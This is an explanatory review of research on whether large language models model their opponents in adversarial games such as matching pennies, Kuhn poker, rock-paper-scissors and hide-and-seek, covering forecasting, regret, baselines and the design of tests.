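# Do large language models model their opponents? Evidence from adversarial games

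## What it means to model an opponent

Opponent modelling means using past observations and prior knowledge to predict what a particular opponent will do. A poker player does it when she remembers that another player bluffs too often. The term comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, but the idea is broader. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the agent's next action, its general type of behaviour, or its goals and plans. One of the oldest examples, fictitious play (1951), only counts the opponent's past moves and assumes that the opponent will go on making each move as often as before.

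Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text, and developers do not build in a separate part for modelling opponents. To have a model play a game, a researcher describes the rules in a prompt, adds the record of earlier rounds and asks for a move. The model often gives a plausible explanation that mentions the opponent, but the explanation may have little to do with how it chose the move. Testing whether a model uses a representation of its opponent to choose moves requires a few ideas from game theory, which two very small games can introduce.

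### Predicting a move

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal the coins at the same time. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ. The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose you are Even, and Odd shows heads 70% of the time, at random. A forecast is the probability you give to each of Odd's possible next moves, and the correct one here is 70% heads, 30% tails. Showing heads earns you an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round, while showing tails loses 0.4. Heads is therefore the best response, the move with the highest expected payoff given the forecast. Regret is the expected payoff a player loses by choosing a different move, which for tails is 0.8.

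You could also ignore Odd's habits and toss your coin. Half the time you would play heads, which averages +0.4, and half the time tails, which averages −0.4, so your overall average would be 0. It would still be 0 if Odd always or never showed heads. If both players toss their coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. It requires no opponent model, but in this case it also gains nothing from Odd's habits.

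Exploitation means departing from equilibrium play to earn more from a particular opponent's weaknesses. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) argue for it in poker in *Bayes' Bluff*, on the grounds that equilibrium strategies are pessimistic. These strategies prepare for a perfect opponent, and they note that neither people nor the best programs are perfect. But a player who departs from equilibrium can be exploited in turn. If you show heads every round and Odd notices, Odd can switch to tails and take 1 from you each time.

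The type of opponent therefore matters a good deal. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used both main types in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play means choosing each move a third of the time. Some of their programs were fixed-pattern opponents, which followed a rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's previous move. Others were adaptive opponents, which looked for sequences in the player's moves and countered the move they predicted next. Beating an adaptive opponent requires pre-emptive counter-play, in which the player predicts how the opponent will respond to the player's own past moves and chooses a move that beats that response.

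### Inferring a hidden card

In matching pennies, the opponent hides only the next move. Many games also have hidden information, facts that affect the outcome but that one player cannot see. One example is Kuhn poker, a three-card game that Harold Kuhn devised to make poker small enough to solve.

The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of 1 and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check, which means passing, or bet 1. After a check, the second player may check or bet 1. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, both players show their cards and the higher one wins.

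You act first, hold the queen and check. The opponent bets. Should you call?

Suppose this opponent always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack with probability b. You have the queen, so before the bet the opponent was equally likely to have the jack or the king. For every two hands, the opponent bets on average once with the king and b times with the jack. After a bet, the chance that the opponent has the jack is therefore b/(1+b). A set of probabilities like this, one for each possible value of something hidden, is called a belief.

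Calling costs 1 and can win the 3 already in the pot. If p is the chance that the opponent holds a jack, calling beats folding when 3p > 1 − p, or p > 1/4. The results below include your ante.

| Bluffing rate b | Chance of a jack | Calling, on average | Folding | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | fold |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | either |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | call |

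Your card and the opponent's bet are the same in every row. Only the opponent model differs, here a single number for how often the opponent bluffs, and that difference changes the best move from a fold to a call. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs at a rate of 1/3, which makes calling and folding equally good for the holder of the queen. An equilibrium player in your seat calls between a third and two thirds of the time, whoever is betting. Against someone who bluffs with every jack, that player wins between a third and two thirds of a unit less, on average, than by always calling each time the situation comes up.

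Over the whole game the gap is large. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, generated 100 random Kuhn poker opponents and calculated what the first player could earn from them. The best response averaged 0.576 a hand. Equilibrium play averaged 0.173, even though Ganzfried picked, for each opponent, whichever equilibrium strategy happened to do best against it. (An opponent who plays the equilibrium holds the first player to a loss of 1/18 a hand.)

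### Why unseen cards make an opponent harder to learn

In real play, unlike the example so far, you have to learn the opponent's habits. This is easy in matching pennies, because every round reveals Odd's whole decision. You count the heads, and if Odd's habits stay the same, the share of heads approaches 70%. Ganzfried notes that the same counting works in turn-based games with no hidden information, if you keep a separate count for each position in which the opponent has had to choose.

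In poker, the cards of a player who folds stay hidden, so counting only the cards shown gives a wrong estimate of how often the player calls. Suppose you hold the king and bet, and the opponent calls with a queen one time in three and never with a jack. In six such hands, the opponent will have, on average, three queens and three jacks. They will call with one queen and fold the other five hands, so you will see only that queen. Based on the cards shown, you would estimate that the opponent calls with 100% of queens, when the true rate is 33%.

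You can correct the error in this case because you know how often the dealer hands out a queen. Correcting it is harder in Texas hold'em, the standard casino game, where your opponent may hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards. Southey and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence. They start from a range of strategies the opponent might use and calculate how well each one explains the hands played. Where both players showed their cards, they use the probability that the strategy assigns to the opponent's actions with those cards. Where somebody folded, they add up that probability over every hand the opponent could have held. Folded hands are still informative, but less so than hands where both players showed their cards. Data may also be scarce, since a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. Southey and colleagues also had to assume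 that the opponent never changes strategy, which they admit is unrealistic.

Another difficulty is that what you learn depends on how you play. If you fold the queen to every bet, you never see directly whether the bets were bluffs. Calling would show you, but against an opponent who never bluffs, each call loses 1 more than folding. Ganzfried points out more generally that a player who always chooses the best response to the current model may fail to collect the observations that would correct it. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, add that patience has a tactical benefit, because punishing a weakness at once shows the opponent that you have found it.

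Cards are the most familiar kind of hidden information in games, but players may instead conceal a role, a set of preferences or a secretly chosen piece. Nashed and Zilberstein also count the opponent's plans and intentions as hidden information, so by their definition a chess player has something to infer even though every piece is in view.

### From history to payoff

The steps so far form a chain, which Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, set out for a hide-and-seek game with the payoffs of matching pennies. With a place added for beliefs about hidden information, it runs:

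history → forecast or belief → best response → move → payoff

The result of each round then becomes part of the history for the next. The steps are worth separating because success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A player can earn the full 0.4 a round in the matching-pennies example with a poor forecast. Anyone who puts the chance of heads at 51% or 99% will show heads, just like someone who has the figure right. A player can also profit without forecasting at all, by repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss. For Even, this amounts to copying Odd's previous move. Against 70% heads, Even then shows heads 70% of the time and earns 0.16 a round. This is why Xie and colleagues treat better play as evidence that a model adapts, but not by itself as evidence that it tracks what the opponent thinks.

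A model can also predict its opponent's move correctly but fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had several open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked for the opponent's next move, LLAMA-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, was right 96.8% of the time. Yet its own play fell short of the best response by an average of 0.97 points a round, while random play would have fallen short by 1 point. These models are old, so the result is little guide to what current ones can do, but it shows that testing whether a model can predict its opponent's move is no substitute for examining the moves it makes itself.

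Nashed and Zilberstein found a related gap in opponent-modelling research that predates tests of language models. Experiments in that research more often reported how accurate the predictions were than how much a player gained by responding to them.

Xie and colleagues also distinguish a forecast of what the opponent will do from a belief about what the opponent expects. In their game, the opponent estimates how likely the other player is to choose each action, and acts on that estimate. The estimate is hidden information, like a card. A player may predict the opponent's moves fairly well from how often each has been played without knowing what the opponent expects, which becomes a problem once those expectations shift.

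### Depth of reasoning

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always opens with rock for no particular reason. Someone who foresees this plays paper, someone who foresees the paper plays scissors, and someone who foresees the scissors plays rock. Depth of reasoning is the number of times a player nests "what they think I will do" in this way. Economists often describe it with level-k models, in which a level-0 player is not strategic and each higher level chooses the best response to the level just below it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) applies this approach to language models.

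In this example, three steps of reasoning lead back to rock, the move of the player who did not reason, so seeing a player choose rock does not reveal whether they reasoned. Zhang and Sarkar find the same problem in a bargaining game from earlier work on language models. If one side claims some of the items, the best response is to claim exactly the rest, and the best response to that is the original claim. An observer who sees only the claim therefore cannot tell a level-0 player from a level-2 player.

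In repeated games, where players also learn, depth takes a slightly different form. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a belief first-order if it comes from tracking how often the opponent makes each choice. A second-order belief takes into account that the opponent is tracking you too, so your choice now will affect what the opponent does later.

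Papers number the levels of opponent modeling differently, so a statement that a model "reaches level 3" means little without a description of what a player at that level does. Xie and colleagues assign order 0 to an opponent that only learns how often the other player takes each action, while Sohail and colleagues would call its beliefs first-order. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) grades the notes that poker-playing models kept on their opponents, using a scale from 0 to 5 that measures something different. Its level 2 is a label such as "aggressive player", and its level 3 is a conditional prediction, for instance that an opponent who bets and then checks is probably weak. Reasoning about what the opponent thinks of the model appears only at level 5.

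### "Theory of mind" and the scope of the question

Most of these papers connect their subject to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Wang and colleagues call opponent modelling a form of theory of mind. Sohail and colleagues prefer the term "mentalization", which for them includes using such inferences to guide one's own choices. Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They also argue that if a system predicts and adapts well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains an explicit model of anyone's mind. Xie and colleagues are stricter. They would want accurate predictions during live play, and tasks in which a player who tracks beliefs chooses different moves from one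 who follows a simple rule.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Researchers can measure forecasts, beliefs, moves and regret without settling it. In the plain sense, an opponent model is information that a player keeps about a particular opponent and uses to predict its moves or hidden state, which doesn't require either player to have a mind.

The open question concerns general-purpose language models that have had no fine-tuning (additional training that changes a model's internal weights) for the game being played. Some programs play poker superbly, including solvers, which compute near-equilibrium strategies, but their strength is not evidence about whether a model trained mostly on text can work out how a stranger plays from a record of a few dozen rounds. Deployed models usually have to learn about people in this way. As Riemer and colleagues note, developers seldom train a model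 further for each person it deals with, so it has to learn about a counterpart from the history it is given. Prompts and memory files, such as the notes in Lin and Hou's poker games, can help with this without changing the weights. A model that uses them is still a general-purpose model, though the notes may account for part of how well it plays.

The question is also limited to contests in which interests conflict, either wholly, as in poker, or partly, as in negotiation. An opponent benefits when you misread it, so it may bluff or change its habits to mislead you, whereas a partner in a cooperative game has reason to be easy to read.

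## Designing a test that separates opponent modelling from good play

A language model can win a game without learning anything about its opponent. To test for opponent modelling, researchers need games, opponents and scores that distinguish it from other ways of winning.

### Why winning is weak evidence

A model can also play well without modelling its opponent by playing an equilibrium strategy. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards. They computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games and had ten language models play against those strategies. The five leading models nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, and 99.1% of the decisions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had zero regret. Each match lasted a single deal, and the models had no information about whom they were playing,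 so they had almost nothing to build an opponent model from.

General skill is also enough to do well against opponents who follow some other strategy. In a separate part of the study, language models wrote programs that played the games by set rules. Shadarevian and colleagues scored the players on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4, from spring 2026, scored 0.81 without knowing the program's strategy and 1.02 with the strategy added to its rulebook (sampling error can push a score above 1). Knowing the strategy therefore raised its score by only about a fifth of the scale.

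Simple rules can also win, such as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a win and switches after a loss. Some opponents lose even to a player who ignores them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) used a rock-paper-scissors program that always plays whatever beats the other player's last move. A player who cycles through rock, scissors and paper, in that order, beats this program in every round after the first.

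A model may also repeat advice from its training data. Georgousis and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, both get 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, and this is the first thing students learn about the game. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, played 16 rounds against a program that alternated between the two moves. With a prompt to think step by step, it scored 64 points in all five runs. That is the highest possible score against this program, but a player who always defects also gets it. The study also estimates the round in which a model "comprehends" its opponent. For these runs the estimate was round 1, before the model had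 seen any of its opponent's moves.

Finally, a model may win simply because its opponent plays badly. In the GENSTRAT tournament, Llama 3.3 70B finished about three chips a game behind the leaders. The weaker models lost mainly because they misjudged the basic strength of their hands, and beating a player who does that doesn't require modelling them.

### An opponent whose rule the researcher knows

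The most useful opponent for a test is a program that calculates a probability for each move and then picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The researcher knows the exact probabilities before every round and can compare the tested model's forecast with them. When the opponent is a person or another language model, the researcher sees only the chosen move.

A known rule also lets researchers choose opponents against whom different ways of playing give different results. Suppose Odd alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies. If Even follows win-stay, lose-shift, it copies Odd's previous move and loses every round. Counting Odd's past moves gives a forecast of about 50% heads, which doesn't help Even choose. A player who notices the alternation wins every round.

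Some opponents are no use for this purpose. Georgousis and colleagues included a rock-paper-scissors program that played the equilibrium strategy. Every strategy averages zero against it, and, as expected, the models' scores stayed near zero.

The drawback of programs is that they are unlike people. Xie and colleagues used programs with explicit beliefs in their hide-and-seek game. They point out that those beliefs provide exact targets for scoring but are not a validated account of how people think.

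### Live play or recorded games

In live play, the model's moves affect what the opponent does next. Only live play can show whether a model copes with an opponent who is learning about it, and how much the model earns. But two models in live play soon have different game histories, and one may forecast better only because its moves drew more revealing replies from the opponent.

A fixed-history test removes this difference. Every model reads the same recorded game and forecasts the same next move, so the researcher can compare their errors directly. However, a model's forecast cannot change the game, and the recorded moves may be ones it would never have made. A model could do well on recorded games and still fail once an opponent reacts to it, so the two kinds of test work best together.

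### Whether to ask for a forecast

If a model only makes moves, the researcher has to guess what it expected its opponent to do. Asking the model to predict the opponent's move gives direct evidence, but it may change how the model plays, because the answer becomes part of the text the model uses to generate what comes next.

Xie and colleagues compared a prompt that asked only for a move with one that first asked for the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning turned off, scored 9.0 points more per 50-round match with the longer prompt when its task was to avoid matching an adaptive opponent (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 14.1). When its task was to match, the gain was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model from Alibaba, did far worse with the longer prompt against a program that played win-stay, lose-shift,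 losing 26.8 points a match in one role and 31.9 in the other. The Qwen comparison is less clean, because the prompts differed in other ways and one instruction was ambiguous. Still, these effects are large enough that having to write down a forecast may change how a model plays.

Researchers can run the game with and without asking the model to predict its opponent's move, to check whether the question changes its play. They can also ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answer cannot affect the live game. But then they cannot be sure that the model made any such prediction when it chose its move.

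### Scoring forecasts and moves

Let q be the true probability that the opponent plays heads and f the model's forecast of it. Let y be 1 if the opponent then plays heads and 0 if it plays tails. Xie and colleagues use three measures:

- Squared error = (f − q)²
- Brier score = (f − y)²
- Regret = expected payoff of the best move − expected payoff of the move chosen

Lower values are better for all three measures. Researchers average the first two over many rounds. Squared error requires the true probability, but the opponent's actual move is enough to calculate the Brier score, which can therefore also be used against people.

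If a forecaster assigns probability f to a move that the opponent plays with probability q, the Brier score averages (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the opponent's own randomness, and no forecaster can remove it. Against an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, a perfect forecast averages 0.21 and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25. A score of 0.21 may therefore be the best possible against one opponent but poor against another.

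The table applies the measures to matching pennies. In each row Even chooses the best response to the forecast.

| True chance of heads | Forecast | Squared error | Average Brier score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

In the second row the forecast is far from the truth but on the right side of 50%, so Even still shows heads and loses nothing. In the last row the forecast is much closer but on the wrong side, which lowers Even's payoff by 0.2 a round. A test therefore has to score both forecasts and moves.

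It is risky to infer understanding from payoffs alone. Georgousis and colleagues define the round of "opponent comprehension" as the earliest one from which the model wins or draws 90% of the remaining rounds. Against the program that plays the move that beats the player's last one, Llama 3.3 70B met this definition from round 1. But its average score was 1 point out of a possible 24, so it must have drawn nearly every round against an opponent it could have beaten almost every time.

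### Baselines

An error of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simpler forecaster would have scored. The least demanding comparison is a constant guess, which in a two-move game is 50% every time. Its Brier score is always 0.25, but its squared error against the opponent's actual probabilities depends on the opponent. If those probabilities stay close to 50%, as they may when the opponent is trying to be unpredictable, the constant guess is hard to beat. A confident forecaster who is often wrong will do worse than the constant guess.

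The next baseline predicts each move from how often the opponent has played it so far. Xie and colleagues use the standard correction for short histories, which adds one imaginary observation of each move. After 7 heads in 10 rounds, the forecast for heads is 8/12, or 67%. If a model beats the constant guess but only matches this baseline, it may only be counting moves. A model that beats this baseline too has picked up something else, such as the order of the moves or the opponent's reaction to its own play.

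The third baseline is an informed predictor, which shows how much better the language model's forecasts could have been. This can be a program that knows the opponent's rule, or a small model trained on many games against the same opponents. If a trained predictor forecasts well from the same history and the language model does not, the history contained useful evidence that the language model failed to use. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trained predictor was trained on many similar opponents.

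GENSTRAT's experiments with disclosed strategies are the equivalent for moves. Telling models how the program played raised their winnings by an average of 0.72 chips a game on the same deals (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). On the 0-to-1 scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to 1.01, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 0.53. The stronger models could clearly use a description of an opponent. Llama's result suggests a different weakness, since a player that gains nothing from being told the full strategy would presumably gain little from inferring part of it.

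### Ruling out memory

Rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma and poker appear many times in the text that language models train on. The main ways to check whether a model is working from memory are to rename the moves, change the payoffs or invent new games.

A test can alter a familiar game by renaming the moves or reversing the rules. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names rock, paper and scissors with other labels, which makes familiar advice harder to apply. Georgousis and colleagues kept the names but reversed the rules, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. A model then has to follow the prompt even though it contradicts what the model learned about the game.

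The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and well behind current models. Each game had 24 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and the prompt included all earlier rounds. The most revealing opponent was a program that repeated a fixed sequence of moves. The table shows average scores against it over five games, with a plain prompt and with one that asked the model to think step by step.

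| Model | Plain, usual rules | Plain, reversed | Step by step, usual rules | Step by step, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 12.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 19.0 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

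With the plain prompt, every model went from a profit to a loss. Thinking step by step largely protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 but not the others. Much of their success under the usual rules therefore seems to have depended on familiar associations between the moves.

The negative scores are odd, though, because a player who chose at random would average zero. A player who predicted the opponent perfectly but countered by the usual rules would lose every round, so some of these models may have predicted the opponent well but misunderstood the rules. They may also have been cycling through the moves out of step with the opponent. The study did not collect forecasts of the opponent's moves, so there is no way to tell.

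Changing the payoffs can test whether a model recalculates its best move. In a second version, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when paper meets rock. In equilibrium, a player then chooses scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, because scissors beats the paper that the larger prize makes attractive. High scores against the program with a fixed sequence do not show that a model has recalculated anything, because a player who knows that rock is coming plays paper under either set of payoffs. The change matters when the forecast is uncertain. If you expect rock 25% of the time, paper 35% and scissors 40%, the best response is scissors under the usual payoffs and paper under the new ones.

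The prisoner's dilemma results have a similar problem. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs to those of the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each playing a copy of itself with the plain prompt, went from 64 points to 96. The models cooperated in every round of both games, and their scores rose because mutual cooperation now paid 6 points instead of 4. The researchers nonetheless take the higher scores as evidence that the models are sensitive to the new incentives. The published scores for the version that changes only the names of the moves cannot be right, because they show several models earning 96 points each against one another, and the stated payoffs allow two players at most 128 between them. These scores were probably swapped with those for the version that changes both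 names and payoffs.

New games are the strongest control. In GENSTRAT, a random seed determines the deck, the number of cards in each hand, the order of betting and any extra phases, such as auctions or chances to see an opponent's card. The software plays each game at random and rejects those that run too long or favour one seat too heavily. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 games, and the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible. One of these, for which nobody has published strategy advice, uses eight cards, lets players risk a chip to peek at the opponent's hand, and gives a bonus for a pair of jacks and a penalty for each king.

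Twelve models played 40,412 matches of these games, and their ranking was almost the same on ten further games that the researchers generated later (rank correlation 0.96). The strong results are therefore unlikely to come from memorised solutions to particular games. As Shadarevian and colleagues say, models could still use general strategic knowledge in new games, and a model trained on a lot of text about poker will have learned that players bluff.

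The tournament controls well for memory but gives models little chance to learn about an opponent, because each match has only one deal and the models have no record of earlier ones. The researchers had another language model grade the players' written reasoning. In games that reward planning ahead, models that planned more tended to win more, but the researchers found no such link for reasoning about the opponent. That is roughly what one would expect with so little chance to learn, and it does not show what would happen over a longer series.

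### How such tests go wrong

Models sometimes give answers that the software cannot read, and excluding these answers can make the models look better than they are. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to make forecasts, and 97% of its 600 forecasts were valid. Its mean squared error was 0.070 on the valid forecasts and 0.098 when each invalid answer counted as an error of 1. A constant guess scored 0.059, so the model did worse by either method. But a model with an error of 0.045 on its valid answers would have done better than the constant guess until the invalid answers were counted, which would have raised its error to 0.074. A warning sign is a score reported without the number of answers it is based on. In live play, researchers often replace unreadable answers with random legal moves, which does little harm if they are rare. In GENSTRAT, these replacements never exceeded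 0.33% of moves.

Models may also favour an option because of its name or its place in the list. If the prompt lists heads first and the opponent plays heads 70% of the time, a model that always picks the first option appears to exploit the opponent perfectly. Reversing the order reveals the bias, because the model then loses 0.4 a round. Sohail and colleagues changed their labels partly because earlier work had found that models choose "1" more often than "2" or "3".

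With too few independent matches, chance results can look like real differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 13.6 points over five games, with a standard deviation of 12.5, about three times what random play would produce. Rounds within a game are not independent, because a model that recognises a repeated sequence wins most of the remaining rounds, while one that doesn't may lose most of them. Treating all 120 rounds as independent would give a standard error of less than 2 points, but the five game totals give 5.6. The fall to −12.4 under the reversed rules is still more than three standard errors. Many smaller differences in the study are too small to distinguish from chance, especially where it used only two games per condition. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by resampling whole matches when they calculate confidence intervals. Shadarevian and colleagues also play each deal twice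 with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck of the cards.

Reasoning models can reach their output limit before they give an answer. In one of the hide-and-seek conditions, Google's Gemma 4 hit the limit on 30 of 1,000 moves, and the software substituted random moves. GPT-5.4 also failed some of Xie and colleagues' forecasting tasks with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They raised the limit to 32,768 in later tests and did not treat the earlier failures as proof that the model couldn't do the tasks. Georgousis and colleagues report a maximum of 50 output tokens for all their models. If that limit applied to the step-by-step prompt, the models had room for only a sentence or two of reasoning before each move, and the scores may understate what they could do.

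## Forecasting the opponent's next move

A player has to predict an opponent's next move before deliberately countering it. The most detailed test of this skill in general-purpose language models is the hide-and-seek experiment that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026.

### Opponents with known beliefs

The game has the same payoffs as matching pennies, with the seeker trying to choose the same place as the hider. A live match lasts 50 rounds, so scores run from −50 to +50, and each condition has 20 matches.

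Three of the six main opponents follow simple rules. One chooses at random with a bias, one gradually favours choices that have won, and one plays win-stay, lose-shift. The other three predict the model's choices. The order-0 program estimates how often the model chooses each place. The order-1 program treats the model as an order-0 learner, so it calculates the estimate such a learner would have formed from the program's own past moves. The order-2 program allows for the possibility that the model uses the order-1 method. Each of the three then uses its prediction to set the probability of its own next move. For example, a seeker program that predicts the model will choose left tends to go left.

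The design comes from *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), in which people played against such programs. People beat the sophisticated ones when they thought they were playing another person, and lost when they thought they were gambling in a casino.

### Calculating, inferring and using a belief

The main forecasting tests used GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort. The model read recorded ten-round matches against the three programs with beliefs and forecast the program's move in every round after the first.

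GPT-5.4 can do the arithmetic needed for forecasting when that is its only task. In one test, it received the program's exact rules and starting values and updated its calculation after each round. This is laborious for the order-2 program, whose state consists of 37 numbers. GPT-5.4's forecast was within 0.001 of the true probability at 52 of 54 points (96.3%). The other two forecasts were missing because one calculation broke off in round 9.

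Its forecasts were much worse when it had to work from the history alone. Over 24 other matches, its mean squared error was 0.064 when it was prompted only for a forecast and 0.059 when it was also prompted to say what the program expected, a difference that could be due to chance. An error of 0.059 means the forecasts typically missed the true probability by about 24 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues also trained a predictor on other matches against these programs. Given the same histories as GPT-5.4, it scored 0.019, a typical error of 14 points. Its training on similar matches gave it an advantage, but its score shows that the histories contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 did not use.

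The comparison with simpler baselines is less clear. As a seeker against the order-2 program, GPT-5.4 forecast less accurately than a constant guess of 50%, even when it also stated a belief. In other sets of matches against the same three programs, the constant guess scored between 0.052 and 0.078, so an overall error of 0.059 is probably not much better than no forecast. Xie and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 would have done by counting the program's past moves.

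The stated beliefs were less accurate than simple baselines. When GPT-5.4 estimated the program's belief about the other player's next move, its error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant guess. In an earlier pilot with six matches, its error was also 0.027, while counting the moves the program had seen gave an error of 0.014.

The constant guess is hard to beat here because ten rounds seldom push a program's belief far from 50%. In the 24 matches, the beliefs were typically about 11 percentage points from 50%. Suppose the model estimates 20% when the program's belief is 45%, and 80% when it is 55%. Both estimates are on the correct side of 50%, but their squared error is 0.0625, against 0.0025 for the constant guess. Xie and colleagues also note that a report can correlate with the true belief and still have a larger error than a constant, but they don't establish how much of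 GPT-5.4's error was of this kind.

GPT-5.4 used a correct belief well when it had one. On 54 decisions from six matches, the researchers replaced the model's own estimate with the program's true belief. The forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. The model chose the best response in 52 decisions (96.3%) instead of 36 (66.7%), and its regret fell by 0.19 points a round (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). With beliefs taken from unrelated matches, its regret was about 0.11 higher than with its own estimates, so those estimates were useful even if they were inaccurate.

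This result doesn't require deep reasoning. If you are the seeker and know that the hider expects you on the left, you only need to see that the hider will probably go right. Working out the hider's expectation from a list of moves is harder, and GPT-5.4 struggled with it.

In the same study, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to forecast these programs' moves, and it had a similar difficulty. Every training prompt described the program's type and settings. On new matches, the model's error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. The researchers then trained it further, leaving out the description half the time. Its error without the description fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the description always present. Forecasts improved for the order-1 and order-2 programs but got worse for the order-0 program. Training can evidently improve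 this kind of inference, but only by giving the model experience of these particular opponents, which a general-purpose model lacks.

The samples are small, every match uses the same two-move game, and ten rounds is little time to learn about an opponent. The results for GPT-5.4 are good evidence that it can use a belief more easily than infer one, but weaker evidence about how well it would forecast over a hundred rounds.

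### Asking for a forecast before the move

In live play, requiring a forecast before each move helped GPT-5.4 as hider against the order-2 program, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by roughly 30 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift.

Other models fell in between. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer open model, changed by +2.1 as seeker and −1.0 as hider against the order-2 program, and both changes could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-14B's change as hider ranged from −4.8 to +21.7, depending on the opponent. Qwen2.5-7B did worse as seeker against all six opponents. Most of these comparisons with open models use older runs with different prompts and settings, so only the large effects are very informative.

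The losses against win-stay, lose-shift may have come from disrupting a simple habit that beats it. A player who alternates between the two places beats this program in every round after the first, in either role, and so earns 50 points, or 48 after losing the first round. Qwen2.5-72B, when it gave only a move, earned exactly 48 in all 20 matches in one role. It may have forecast the program perfectly, or it may have simply alternated. If the 32B model was doing well through a similar habit, a prompt that made it write out a strategy and a prediction could have broken the habit without replacing it with anything better.

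Weaker models also had trouble turning a forecast into a reply. In a separate set of matches against the order-2 program, Qwen2.5-7B named the opponent's next move, then its own best reply, then its final move. The seeker's best reply is to copy the predicted move, but the model named the correct reply in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 as hider. GPT-5.4 chose a reply that fitted its forecast in all 54 decisions of a small test on recorded games. If a model often picks the wrong reply to its forecast, a more accurate forecast could even lower its score.

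Xie and colleagues also report that the larger Qwen models, 32B and 72B, correctly predicted the order-2 program's move 60% and 64% of the time on recorded games. In live play against the program, they chose the winning move only 33% and 37% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random choice. The gap is only suggestive because the two measures come from different set-ups, but it is consistent with a model detecting some regularity in recorded games while making moves that the program can easily predict.

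The idea of asking for a forecast before a move is older than these models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 coordinated better when it predicted the other player's move before choosing its own, and that it began alternating in round 6. Coordination is easier than competition in one respect, because a partner gains when you predict its move correctly. Sohail and colleagues found that a similar method, Social Chain-of-Thought prompting, raised language models' average payoffs in a competitive game.

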